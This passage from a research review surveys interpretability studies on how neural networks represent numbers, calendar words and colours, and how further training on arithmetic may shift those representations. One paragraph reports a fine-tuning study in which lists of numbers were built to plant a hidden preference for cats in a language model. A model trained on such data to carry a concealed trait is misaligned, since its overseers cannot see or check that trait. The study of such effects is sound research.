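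The geometry depends on the architecture as well as the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in earlier work, networks without attention learned all the frequencies, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer. The theorem by Li and colleagues may not apply to transformers, because it assumes a polynomial activation function instead of the usual kind.

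### Predicting the shape from the task's symmetry

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that the symmetries of a task determine the shape of its embeddings. For modular addition, the symmetries are that order and grouping don't matter: x + y = y + x, and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). They trained one-layer transformers on three kinds of task:

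| Task | Items | Share used for training | Structure of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modular operations, including subtraction and multiplication | numbers modulo 113 | 30% | circles |
| Distance between two points on a graph | 49 to 343 points | 80% | a path, a cycle, a cylinder, a hypercube, or a grid in two or three dimensions |
| Which of two people is older, taller or heavier | 49 or 27 people | 20% | a grid in two or three dimensions |

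Hwang and Park plotted the principal components of the embeddings and found roughly the expected shapes. The 7 × 7 × 7 grid is the closest to Fraser's colour cube. Here too the model had only arbitrary symbols, but it learned from the number of steps between points rather than from mixtures, so averaging is not the only rule that can produce a grid.

The evidence for the shapes is mainly pictures, and the theory covers only the simplest cases. The proof for modular addition starts by placing the numbers on a line segment whose ends are joined. This assumes a loop, so the proof doesn't explain why training would produce one. For the comparison task, Hwang and Park claim that the items must form a grid, but their proof for one dimension establishes only the order of the items, not equal spacing. Their formula for multiplication also divides the circle into p parts, but it should be p − 1 because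 0 is not a power of any other number.

Hwang and Park's evidence on timing is more informative. In 20 runs per task, they measured how far the model's predictions violated the symmetries, for example by giving different answers to x + y and y + x. Runs whose violations fell below a certain level had nearly always reached perfect test accuracy, and the others had not. In most cases, the shape became visible in a plot only after the model had solved the task, as weight decay reduced the number of dimensions in use.

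They also added a penalty for violating the symmetries, which made the models generalise sooner, by up to a factor of about 100 in a test without weight decay. They interpret this as evidence that learning the symmetries causes generalisation. Alternatively, the penalty may help by giving the model more information. If the training set contains 30 percent of ordered pairs, then about 51 percent of pairs appear in it in at least one order. A model that has to treat both orders alike can therefore work out the answers to many pairs outside the training set.

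### Commutativity, zero and subgroups

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers could extract general algebraic ideas from models trained only to give answers. They trained transformers and simpler networks on modular addition, combining permutations, and combining rotations and reflections of a polygon.

Kvinge and colleagues tested for commutativity by checking whether a model gave the same answer to a + b and b + a, even when that answer was wrong. In five transformers trained on addition modulo 100, this agreement recovered sooner during training than agreement between other pairs with equal sums. The activations for a + b and b + a were also more similar. If one of the numbers had never appeared as an input, the two answers still agreed more often than chance. They call the evidence from each test weak, and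 note that a transformer's design already favours commutativity because it uses the same embedding for a number in either position.

The models showed no sign of treating 0 as special. Accuracy on sums such as a + 0 rose together with accuracy on other sums, and no model reliably answered a + 0 with a when a had never appeared as an input in training. But this second test may be impossible to pass, because a network usually has separate weights for a symbol as an input and as an answer. If the symbol never appears as an input in training, the network has no way to learn which answer it corresponds to, even if it has learned that adding 0 changes nothing.

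The clearest result concerns subgroups, which are sets where adding any two members gives a member of the same set. The even numbers, for example, are a subgroup under addition modulo 100. Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether both inputs came from a given subgroup, and compared them with probes for random sets of the same size. The probes generally did much better on subgroups, especially in later layers, but some models that were highly accurate at modular addition had probe scores close to chance.

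Different frequencies could explain some of this variation in the modular models. At frequency 50, all the even numbers modulo 100 are at one point and all the odd numbers are at the opposite point, so a linear probe can separate them easily. At frequency 7, odd and even numbers alternate round the circle, and no straight line can separate them. Two models could therefore add equally well while only one has a direction for even numbers. Kvinge and colleagues did not report which frequencies their models used, so this explanation is untested.

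### Forcing the vectors onto a sphere

If circles are the natural solution, keeping vectors at a fixed length might help a model learn them. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposed this constraint as a way to skip the long period of memorisation. Its effect also matters for Fraser's colour transformers, which rescale their vectors to length 1.

The original method changed several things at once. It fixed the length of vectors in the residual stream, normalised the output weights, multiplied the output scores by 10, initialised the embeddings as sines and cosines, and removed weight decay. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) separated the effects of these changes using 960 runs. The table gives their results for one-layer models trained on addition modulo 113, with weight decay and without the sine and cosine initialisation. Each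 setting had ten runs of up to 50,000 epochs, and a run succeeded if its test accuracy rose above 95 percent. The epoch counts are averages over successful runs.

| Output weights normalised | Scores multiplied by | Free vector length | Fixed vector length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 2 of 10, 44,100 epochs | 10 of 10, 4,500 epochs | 10 times |
| No | 10 | 10 of 10, 21,900 epochs | 10 of 10, 2,760 epochs | 8 times |
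| Yes | 1 | 10 of 10, 24,680 epochs | 10 of 10, 660 epochs | 37 times |
| Yes | 10 | 10 of 10, 9,420 epochs | 10 of 10, 820 epochs | 11 times |

Fixing the length made a large difference here, but models could generalise without it. No fixed-length run succeeded without either weight decay or normalised output weights. Hampton and colleagues caution that fixing the length also changes the size of the numbers that reach the output, so the speed-up may not be due to geometry.

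The full method also failed on tasks where we would expect it to work. It succeeded in all ten runs on multiplication modulo 113 and on addition modulo 97, but in only one of ten on subtraction modulo 113 and none on addition modulo 59, although the theory predicts circles for all four. Hampton and colleagues used the same starting frequencies for every p and did no matching runs without the method, so the cause of these failures is unclear. With 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, the method failed in every run, while models trained in the ordinary way could still generalise at those depths.

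The study also shows that a model can generalise while its embeddings use many dimensions. After 50,000 epochs, the embeddings had an average effective dimensionality of 80.2 with the full method and 22.9 with ordinary training. The full method has no weight decay, so this result agrees with Hwang and Park's view that weight decay simplifies the geometry after a model has generalised. A plot of the first two or three principal components may therefore miss most of the structure in a model that has generalised quickly.

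### A colour grid that wraps round

None of these studies tests modular addition on colours. An experiment could give Fraser's model the same 216 symbols but add the levels in each channel modulo 6. If the model represented each channel as its own circle, the cube would become a product of three circles. A linear probe could still explain up to 69 percent of the variance in the levels, because six points round a circle stay partly in order when projected onto a line. A plot of the probe's predictions might look like a distorted cube.

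The model could also use waves that mix the channels, such as one that depends on the sum of the red and green levels. Several such waves together could identify every colour, but a linear probe for red alone would score 0. A Fourier transform over all three levels at once would detect both arrangements, so it would be a better first test than a probe for the cube.

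## Numbers in models trained on ordinary addition and on text

Because ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, a model could place the numbers along a straight line in order of size and add them by averaging, as in the colour cube. But each digit of a written number returns to 0 after 9. The last digit of 38 + 47 depends only on the 8 and the 7, which add up to 15, so it is 5. Language models trained on text have both a scale for size and circles for digits. Whether a model trained only on addition forms the circles seems to depend on how its tokenizer splits numbers.

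### A periodic signal is not enough

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 across many kinds of model. The Llama 3 tokenizer makes each of these numbers a single token, so the tokens themselves don't show that 37 and 47 share a last digit.

They ran two tests. In the first, they took a Fourier transform of the embeddings in number order and looked for spikes, which are waves much stronger than those of neighbouring periods. In the second, they fitted a linear probe to predict the remainder when a number is divided by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa,

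κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. A κ of 0.85 for the last digit means that the probe gets about 87 percent right.

Every system trained on ordinary text, including static word vectors such as GloVe and fastText, had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The spikes appeared even in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. Writers use round numbers more than others, so the frequencies rise at every tenth number. But you can't tell from a number's frequency whether it ends in 1 or 3.

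Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe needs some periodic signal to succeed, but that the signal doesn't guarantee success. The signal means that numbers with different last digits have different average vectors, but these groups still overlap if the vectors within each group vary much more than the averages do. This happened in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Its signal at period 10 was stronger than a transformer's, but its κ was about 0, compared with 0.85 for the transformer. Adding residual connections, which transformers also have, raised the LSTM's κ to 0.39.

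Researchers who find a period with a Fourier transform should therefore also check it with a probe. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including the one by Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from Fourier spectra. The criticism applies less to Nanda and colleagues, who also tested their frequencies with interventions.

### What text contributes

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text to find out which features of text make the groups separable. They changed either the text or the model's access to it, in one way at a time.

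| Change | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 0.77 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 0.53 |
| One number visible at a time | 0.45 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 0.72 |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 0.41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 0.29 |
| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

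The spikes remained after every change, so number frequencies are enough to produce them. Separable groups require more information, some of it from the words around a number and some from other numbers nearby.

The separable groups also reflect the decimal system. In these models, probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance. Eight public models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters all had nearly perfect scores for 2, 5 and 10, but only the largest, DeepSeek-V3, did well for 7, with a κ of 0.84.

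Fu and colleagues then trained two of their models further on addition. The model first trained on unaltered text learned faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers. Separable groups may have helped, but the random numbers also left the second model with almost nothing else to learn about numbers from text.

### Nine-digit and three-digit addition

The sharpest contrast comes from models of the same design that started from random weights and were trained only on addition. In one task, the models added numbers of one to nine digits, with up to three digits per token. In the other, they added pairs of numbers whose sum was at most 999, so every number was a single token. Fu and colleagues trained models on each task with two optimisers (methods of adjusting the weights) and two random starts per optimiser.

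| | Nine-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per number | one to three | one |
| Fourier spikes | at periods 2, 5 and 10 | vary between runs |
| Linear probes for remainders by 2, 5 and 10 | nearly perfect | near chance |
| Circular probe for the last digit | 84% | 11% |

The circular probe chooses among ten evenly spaced directions, one for each digit, so guessing would score 10 percent.

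Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenisation. Take this sum, with commas marking the boundaries between tokens:

123,456,789 + 111,222,333 = 234,679,122

To get the last token, the model has to add 789 and 333 to get 1,122 and keep only 122. The token before it is 456 + 222 plus the carried 1. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the model has to learn modular addition as part of ordinary addition. The models also use their embedding table as output weights, so learning to distinguish the possible answers directly changes the embeddings.

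In the three-digit task, no sum exceeds 999. The equations would be the same if numbers wrapped round at 1,000 or at 1,111, so they favour no particular period.

Another experiment changed only the tokenizer. On six-digit addition, models with three digits per token developed the decimal periods, while models with mostly one token per number did not. This is good evidence for the tokenisation account, although the second tokenizer also needs up to a million number tokens, so each one probably appears much less often in training.

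The account is less clear about why the periods are 2, 5 and 10. Many other frequencies would also work for addition modulo 1,000, just as many work modulo 113. Fu and colleagues point out that addition modulo 10 splits into two smaller problems, modulo 2 and modulo 5, because 2 and 5 have no common factor. In base 15, their models developed separable groups for 3, 5 and 15, as this explanation predicts. In base 16, which has no such split, the probes stayed at chance. But in base 16 the sum of two odd numbers is still even, so a wave of period 2 would be useful there too, and its absence needs some further explanation. (Colour hex codes are base-16 numerals, but language models learn them from text that also contains decimal numbers, so this result may not apply to them.)

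The score of 11 percent also doesn't rule out number geometry in the three-digit model. If the model placed the numbers 0 to 999 perfectly in order along a line, a probe for the last digit could score at most 10.9 percent. The probe could divide the line into at most ten stretches, one for each last digit, but every long stretch contains all ten digits about equally often. A probe for the size of the number would test for such a line.

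Some of the three-digit models also failed to learn addition well enough to solve new equations. Of the two runs with the AdamW optimiser, one learned to do so after a delay and the other never did. But failure to learn can't fully explain the contrast, because linear probes for remainders were generally near chance in the three-digit models, including those that had learned to add.

### Size and several periods on a helix

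Models trained on general text do use periodic structure when they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three of them, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation at a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted table of weights. The first entry represents size along a line, and each cosine and sine pair represents a circle. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same name for the version with four periods. For 37, the period-10 circle gives the 7, and the period-2 circle shows that the number is odd.

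To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a sum such as 25 + 30 and replaced the activation at 25 with the helix's prediction for another number, such as 40. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for the new answer, 70. The table gives the largest average increase at any layer.

| Replacement for the activation | Increase in the new answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
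| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components of the real activation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix reproduced 86 percent of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, and removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix. Leaving out the line caused only a small loss, but size may still matter, because the period-100 circle also orders the numbers from 0 to 99 by size.

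Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the trigonometric method found in modular addition. In GPT-J, the feed-forward networks of layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the answer, and those of later layers read it out. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, and the evidence is weaker for Llama. The helix also doesn't fully explain how GPT-J represents numbers, because the nine principal components worked better than the helix when the task was to multiply by 1.5.

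### Reading and changing individual digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and about 80 percent affected only one digit of the answer. If the model stored only each number's approximate size, we would expect its answers to be slightly too high or too low.

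They fitted a separate circular probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on 200 held-out numbers. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the base-10 probes got every digit right for 91 percent of numbers in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Base-5 probes scored 67 and 72 percent, and probes for the other bases scored below 20 percent. Mistral gives each digit its own token and Llama doesn't, so the decimal structure isn't simply a result of splitting numbers into digits.

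Placing the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. But this test requires an angle accurate to within 0.09 degrees, compared with 18 degrees for a decimal digit, so it can't rule out that the models also store the number's rough size.

To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva reversed an activation along the two directions of one digit's probe. This half turn should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, so reversing the tens digit in "375 + 0 =" should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An intervention on a linear code for size succeeded in less than 1 percent of cases. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the model may also have other copies of the number.

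These results don't clearly distinguish separate digit codes from a helix. On a period-100 circle, the numbers from 30 to 39 occupy an arc of about 32 degrees. That fits within the 36 degrees that a circular probe allows for the digit 3, so the probe could read the tens digit perfectly from the helix. Half a turn on the same circle adds 50, as it would with separate digit codes. A better test would compare 39 and 40, which are next to each other on the helix but should be a full digit apart in a pure tens code.

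### Weekdays and months

Calendar words show most clearly how a geometry learned from language can serve arithmetic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then tested GPT-2, Mistral and Llama 3 8B on questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

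| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing, although it has the circles.

Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe to Llama's and Mistral's activations at the day or month. They moved an activation from one day's point on the circle to another's, for example from Monday's to Thursday's, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the models towards the answer for Thursday almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the day that the models need for the task.

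Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months using ordinary addition rather than by moving round the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at layer 18, while a circle for the answer isn't reliably present at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25.

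The best evidence comes from transplanting activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of an activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. Transplants in this direction gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases. The answers also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. The model represents the sum using waves with decimal periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than a period of 12.

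The same 28 neurons at layer 18 contribute to sums of plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), extra training on the months task sharpened the decimal circles but not the others, which is further evidence that the task depends on decimal addition.

The two accounts can both be right, because Engels and colleagues changed the month in the question but not the method of addition. The model can read August from the circle, treat it as 8, add in decimal, and convert the result back into a month. In that case, the model uses the geometry from language to represent the input and help express the answer, but not to add. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

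Researchers also disagree about whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the activation round the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event.

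Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states, with nothing meaningful between them. A similar test on colours would be useful because real hues are continuous. If a point halfway between blue and green made a model respond as though the colour were teal, its hue circle would have meaningful points between the named colours.

### Symbols with no fixed meaning

All these geometries depend on symbols keeping the same meaning. Todd and colleagues removed that condition. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to 200 equations, such as "kb = i", and randomly reassigned the symbols' meanings in every sequence. The equations came from small groups, including addition modulo 3 to 10 and combinations of rotations and reflections. If k stands for 2 in one sequence and 7 in the next, its embedding can't store a position on a number circle.

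The model still became almost perfectly accurate, even on some groups it had not seen in training. Many answers could be copied from earlier equations, so Todd and colleagues also tested sequences in which neither the question nor its reversed form had appeared before. The model remained accurate, and they identified several strategies that didn't require a number circle:

| Strategy | Example | Accuracy on matching tests with 50 equations |
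|---|---|---|
| Copying in reverse order | "ck = f" gives "kc = f" | 98% |
| Recognising the element that changes nothing | "dc = c" shows that "dp = p" | 99% |
| Ruling out answers | "xb = g" shows that "xy" is not g | 97% |
| Combining several equations | "xg = f", "gd = y" and "fd = z" give "xy = z" | 60% |

Unlike models that use the second strategy, the fixed-symbol models that Kvinge and colleagues studied showed no sign of treating 0 as special. When symbols change meaning in every sequence, a model that recognises the element that changes nothing can quickly answer every question containing it. With fixed symbols, a model can learn the results for 0 in the same way as for any other number.

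The study doesn't rule out temporary geometry in later activations, because a model could work out positions from the equations as it reads them. It does mean a failed probe on the embeddings is weak evidence about whether a model can do arithmetic. If Fraser randomly reassigned his 216 colours in every sequence, the embeddings could not form an RGB cube either, however well the model learned to mix them.

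## Training a language model further on arithmetic

A language model trained on text has a colour geometry that agrees only weakly with CIELAB. Further training on arithmetic could leave this geometry unchanged, move it as a whole or break it up. No published study appears to have measured it in the same model before and after such training. Indirect evidence, from the mechanics of training and from studies of other kinds of knowledge, suggests that colour information would probably survive moderate arithmetic training, even if a probe fitted beforehand stopped working.

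### Colour words that never appear in the equations

Suppose a researcher trains a model on bare equations such as "347 + 85 = 432". Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. The model never looks up the embedding of "red", so that embedding has no effect on the error. Its gradient is zero, and training leaves it unchanged.

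Weight decay still shrinks unused embeddings. In AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, 10,000 steps shorten an unused embedding by about 1 percent. All the unused embeddings shrink by the same factor, so the angles and relative distances between colours stay the same.

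This argument requires separate tables for input and output, as in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2 uses one table for both. In a shared table, the row for "red" also serves to score "red" as a possible next token. The score is the dot product of the row with the final activation h, and the model turns all the scores into probabilities. When the correct token is a digit, the gradient on the row for "red" is

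p(red) × h

where p(red) is the probability that the model gave to "red". Training therefore pushes the row away from h, although the word never appears in the data.

The vector h is the same for every candidate token, so a plain gradient step moves all the colour words in the same direction by different amounts. If the model gave every colour the same probability, the straight-line distances between them would not change, but the angles between them, measured from the origin, would. The gradients also shrink once the model has learned that only digits follow an equals sign. AdamW partly offsets this because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so even small gradients can produce noticeable steps.

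Word problems remove this protection entirely, because a question about drawing red and blue balls from a bag gives "red" and "blue" a gradient whichever kind of embedding table the model has.

### A common shift in the deeper layers

The attention and feed-forward weights process every token, so training on numbers can change the activations for colours. Take a single linear step inside a layer, y = Mx. If the model trains on a number with the vector x(n), plain gradient descent changes M by −η g x(n)ᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to y. The output for "red" then changes by

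−η g [x(n) · x(red)]

and the difference between the outputs for "red" and "blue" changes by

−η g [x(n) · (x(red) − x(blue))]

Activations for unrelated words often have a large component in common, so the first dot product is rarely zero and the colours will move. The second is zero if the number's vector has no component along the direction that separates red from blue, and then the two colours move together. This is only a rough guide, because real layers are nonlinear and each one receives altered input from the layer below. It suggests that the colours would first shift as a group, and would move relative to each other only if the model uses some of the same directions for numbers and colours.

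There is good evidence that narrow training shifts a model's activations in a similar way across texts, even texts unrelated to the training data. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned versions of seven language models. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the change in middle-layer activations across texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. The average change was related to the training data. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it decoded into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model write recipes.

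The training data for one of the 33 models consisted only of lists of numbers. The lists were designed to give the model a preference for cats, and the shift in its activations on ordinary text decoded into words such as "cat" and "kitty". Training on numbers alone can therefore change activations for text without numbers, although these lists carried a hidden preference that ordinary sums would not.

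A shift that is the same for every colour leaves the distances between colours unchanged, but it can greatly lower the R² of a probe fitted before the shift. If the shift moves every prediction by one standard deviation of the coordinates, a perfect probe's R² falls from 1 to 0, even though the distances between its predictions are still exactly right.

### Output changes faster than activations

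A model may stop producing certain outputs long before it loses the information about them. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured both changes in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Each symbol in the grammar could expand into any of six pairs of lower-level symbols, and four rounds of expansion turned one symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens. The researchers then trained the models further on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol.

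The deleted pairs soon fell from half of the pairs the model generated to nearly zero. Luo and colleagues then replaced a permitted pair in the input with a deleted one that had the same meaning. The activations barely changed, so the model still treated the two as equivalent. This equivalence took orders of magnitude more steps to break down than the model took to stop generating the deleted pairs.

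The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, η. A gradient that keeps pointing the same way moves a weight by about η × t in t steps, while random fluctuations move it by about η × √t. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Across three learning rates, the time for the output to change scaled as 1/η, and the time for the activations to change scaled as 1/η². Luo and colleagues conclude that the old equivalences were lost through accumulated noise rather than actively erased by training.

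Strong enough weight decay sped up this loss, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, which would be a million steps at the settings used above for the embeddings. Weight decay is harmless to unused embeddings because it shrinks them all equally, but in the shared layers it can shrink weights that arithmetic training doesn't maintain. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their original values slowed the loss and could preserve the equivalences.

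The closest parallel to colour is an experiment in which Luo and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on English and French text, then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before 100 steps of English-only training, but its activations for French began to deteriorate only after about 100. When French text returned to the training data before that point, the model recovered French immediately, but it relearned much more slowly when the text returned later. Arithmetic data would similarly lack colour words. However, English-only training continues part of what the model was already doing, while equations may be more like new rules than a narrower selection of text. When Luo and colleagues trained on new grammar rules instead, forgetting and relearning followed a less simple pattern.

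The idea of using probes to separate these kinds of loss comes from earlier work on images. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, point out that merely reordering a network's features would make its old output layer useless without destroying any information. They therefore measured forgetting by fitting the best linear classifier before and after a new task. In one test, a network learned to recognise five classes of image and then five others. Its accuracy on the original classes fell from about 85 to 64 percent, but newly fitted probes lost much less:

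| Part of the network | Probe before the new task | New probe after it | CKA between old and new activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| Fourth block | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| Fifth block | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| Last block | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

The CKA figures come from an earlier study with the same set-up. In the fifth block, CKA is low but the probe lost only about 1 point, so the geometry can change a lot without destroying the information. The losses were larger after more tasks. After a sequence of ten tasks, one network's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 82 to 21 percent, while a new probe reached 65 percent.

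These probes only had to sort images into classes, which is easier than recovering coordinates. A language model might keep enough information to separate reds from blues while losing the differences between shades of blue.

### Supervised and reinforcement training on mathematics

A language model can be trained on arithmetic through supervised training, where it imitates written solutions, or through reinforcement learning, where it writes its own solutions and is rewarded when the answer is right. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same mathematics questions for both. A larger model wrote the solutions for supervised training, with its "thinking" mode either on or off.

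The shift in each model's activations is the distance between their average positions before and after training. These averages are taken over inputs and layers, after projecting the activations onto their first two principal components. The non-reasoning tests cover conversation, following instructions and common sense.

| Training | Maths score | Non-reasoning score | Shift on maths | Shift on non-reasoning inputs |
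|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 45.7 | – | – |
| Supervised, without thinking | 32.3 | 29.0 | 21.4 | 113.7 |
| Supervised, with thinking | 49.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 | 8.5 | 36.9 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that supervised training causes substantial drift, while reinforcement learning preserves the structure of general knowledge. The scores do differ between the methods, but the amount of drift explains the difference poorly. On non-reasoning inputs, which are the most like colour descriptions, the supervised model with thinking drifted almost exactly as far as the model trained by reinforcement learning, but scored less than half as high.

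The measure also doesn't capture how the colours are arranged relative to one another. It tracks the centre of a set of activations, so it would be large if all the colours moved together and zero if they swapped places around a fixed centre. In addition, the training data consisted of worked problems, which contain far more ordinary language than bare sums do.

Other evidence supports the idea that reinforcement learning changes activations less than supervised training does. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which activations after reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original model, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after supervised training on another model's reasoning. The representation of colour could still change more than the activations as a whole,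 because it may account for only a small part of each one.

### Old probes and rotated directions

Tsatsos's main experiment tested whether a probe fitted to one model still works on the model's successors. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones in four base models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Each base model had two successors, one trained on 800,000 samples curated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and one trained to follow instructions. In the successors, the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, started at 0.88 to 0.93 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

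Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to harmfulness, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and the reasoning training rotated them about as much as the harmfulness direction. It is reasonable to expect something similar for colour directions.

The effect on a colour probe would depend on where the directions turned. Suppose that the probe was perfect at first and that the colour axes turned by 30 degrees towards directions that the probe ignores. The probe would then read every coordinate at cos 30° = 0.87 of its proper size, and R² would still be 0.98. If instead the hue plane turned by 30 degrees within itself, so that each hue moved round towards the next, R² for the a and b coordinates would be

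2 cos 30° − 1 = 0.73

and at 60 degrees it would be 0. No distance between colours changes in the second case. A harmfulness probe has only one direction to read, so Tsatsos's result can't show whether a colour probe would survive this kind of turn.

A probe can fail when it is reused on activations other than those it was fitted to. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 on a model's original activations but only 0.16 to 0.73 after the researchers adapted the model through its prompt. Padding the original prompt to the same length lowered the scores similarly, so much of the failure may have been unrelated to what the model had learned. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred from a small model to a larger one of the same family worked reasonably well on most datasets but not on those for code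 and language. Refitting the probes on the larger model restored their performance, which shows that the larger model had the information in a form the transferred probes could not use.

### Mixing arithmetic with other tasks

The order of training may matter as much as its content. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on operations on lists of numbers, either one operation at a time or several together. The operations included maximum, minimum, median, modular addition and modular multiplication, mostly modulo 20.

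Models trained only on addition had weakly structured number embeddings. When models learned addition and multiplication together, their embeddings separated odd numbers from even ones. With a modulus of 45, the embeddings also clustered numbers by their remainders after division by 3 and 5. Joint training with compatible operations allowed models 2 to 7 times smaller to learn addition. The benefit disappeared when Both and colleagues replaced the addition table with a shuffled one. Adding maximum and median to the training then made the shuffled table harder to learn, presumably because the order of the numbers didn't help with it.

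The method may partly explain the weak structure for addition alone. Both and colleagues averaged tables of cosine similarity over several trained models before plotting them. If the numbers lay on circles of different frequencies in different models, the circles would partly cancel out in the average, but a split between odd and even numbers would remain.

The study shows that the other tasks in the mix can determine which geometry a model forms for the same symbols. It is weaker evidence about colour, because its tasks all used the same numbers, whereas colour words and sums may share no tokens. Training on a mixture of equations and ordinary text should still preserve colour geometry better than training on equations alone, because the text produces a gradient whenever the model predicts colour words badly. Minder and colleagues found that mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data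 removed most of the average shift, though the model sometimes learned its target less well.

In another experiment, Both and colleagues trained models on tasks in sequence. Models that had first learned maximum and median could learn addition at about a seventh of the usual model size. This shows that structure from earlier training can help with arithmetic, but not how much of that structure remains afterwards.

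### A test for colour

A direct test would start from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Loyola and colleagues have already measured the colours in both, and one has separate tables while the other has a shared one. The researcher would train a copy of each model on each of four datasets, with the same number of tokens and the same learning rate:

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Correct equations | the arithmetic training itself |
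| The same equations with shuffled answers | shows whether learning to add matters, or only reading numbers |
| Equations mixed equally with ordinary text | shows whether text protects the colours |
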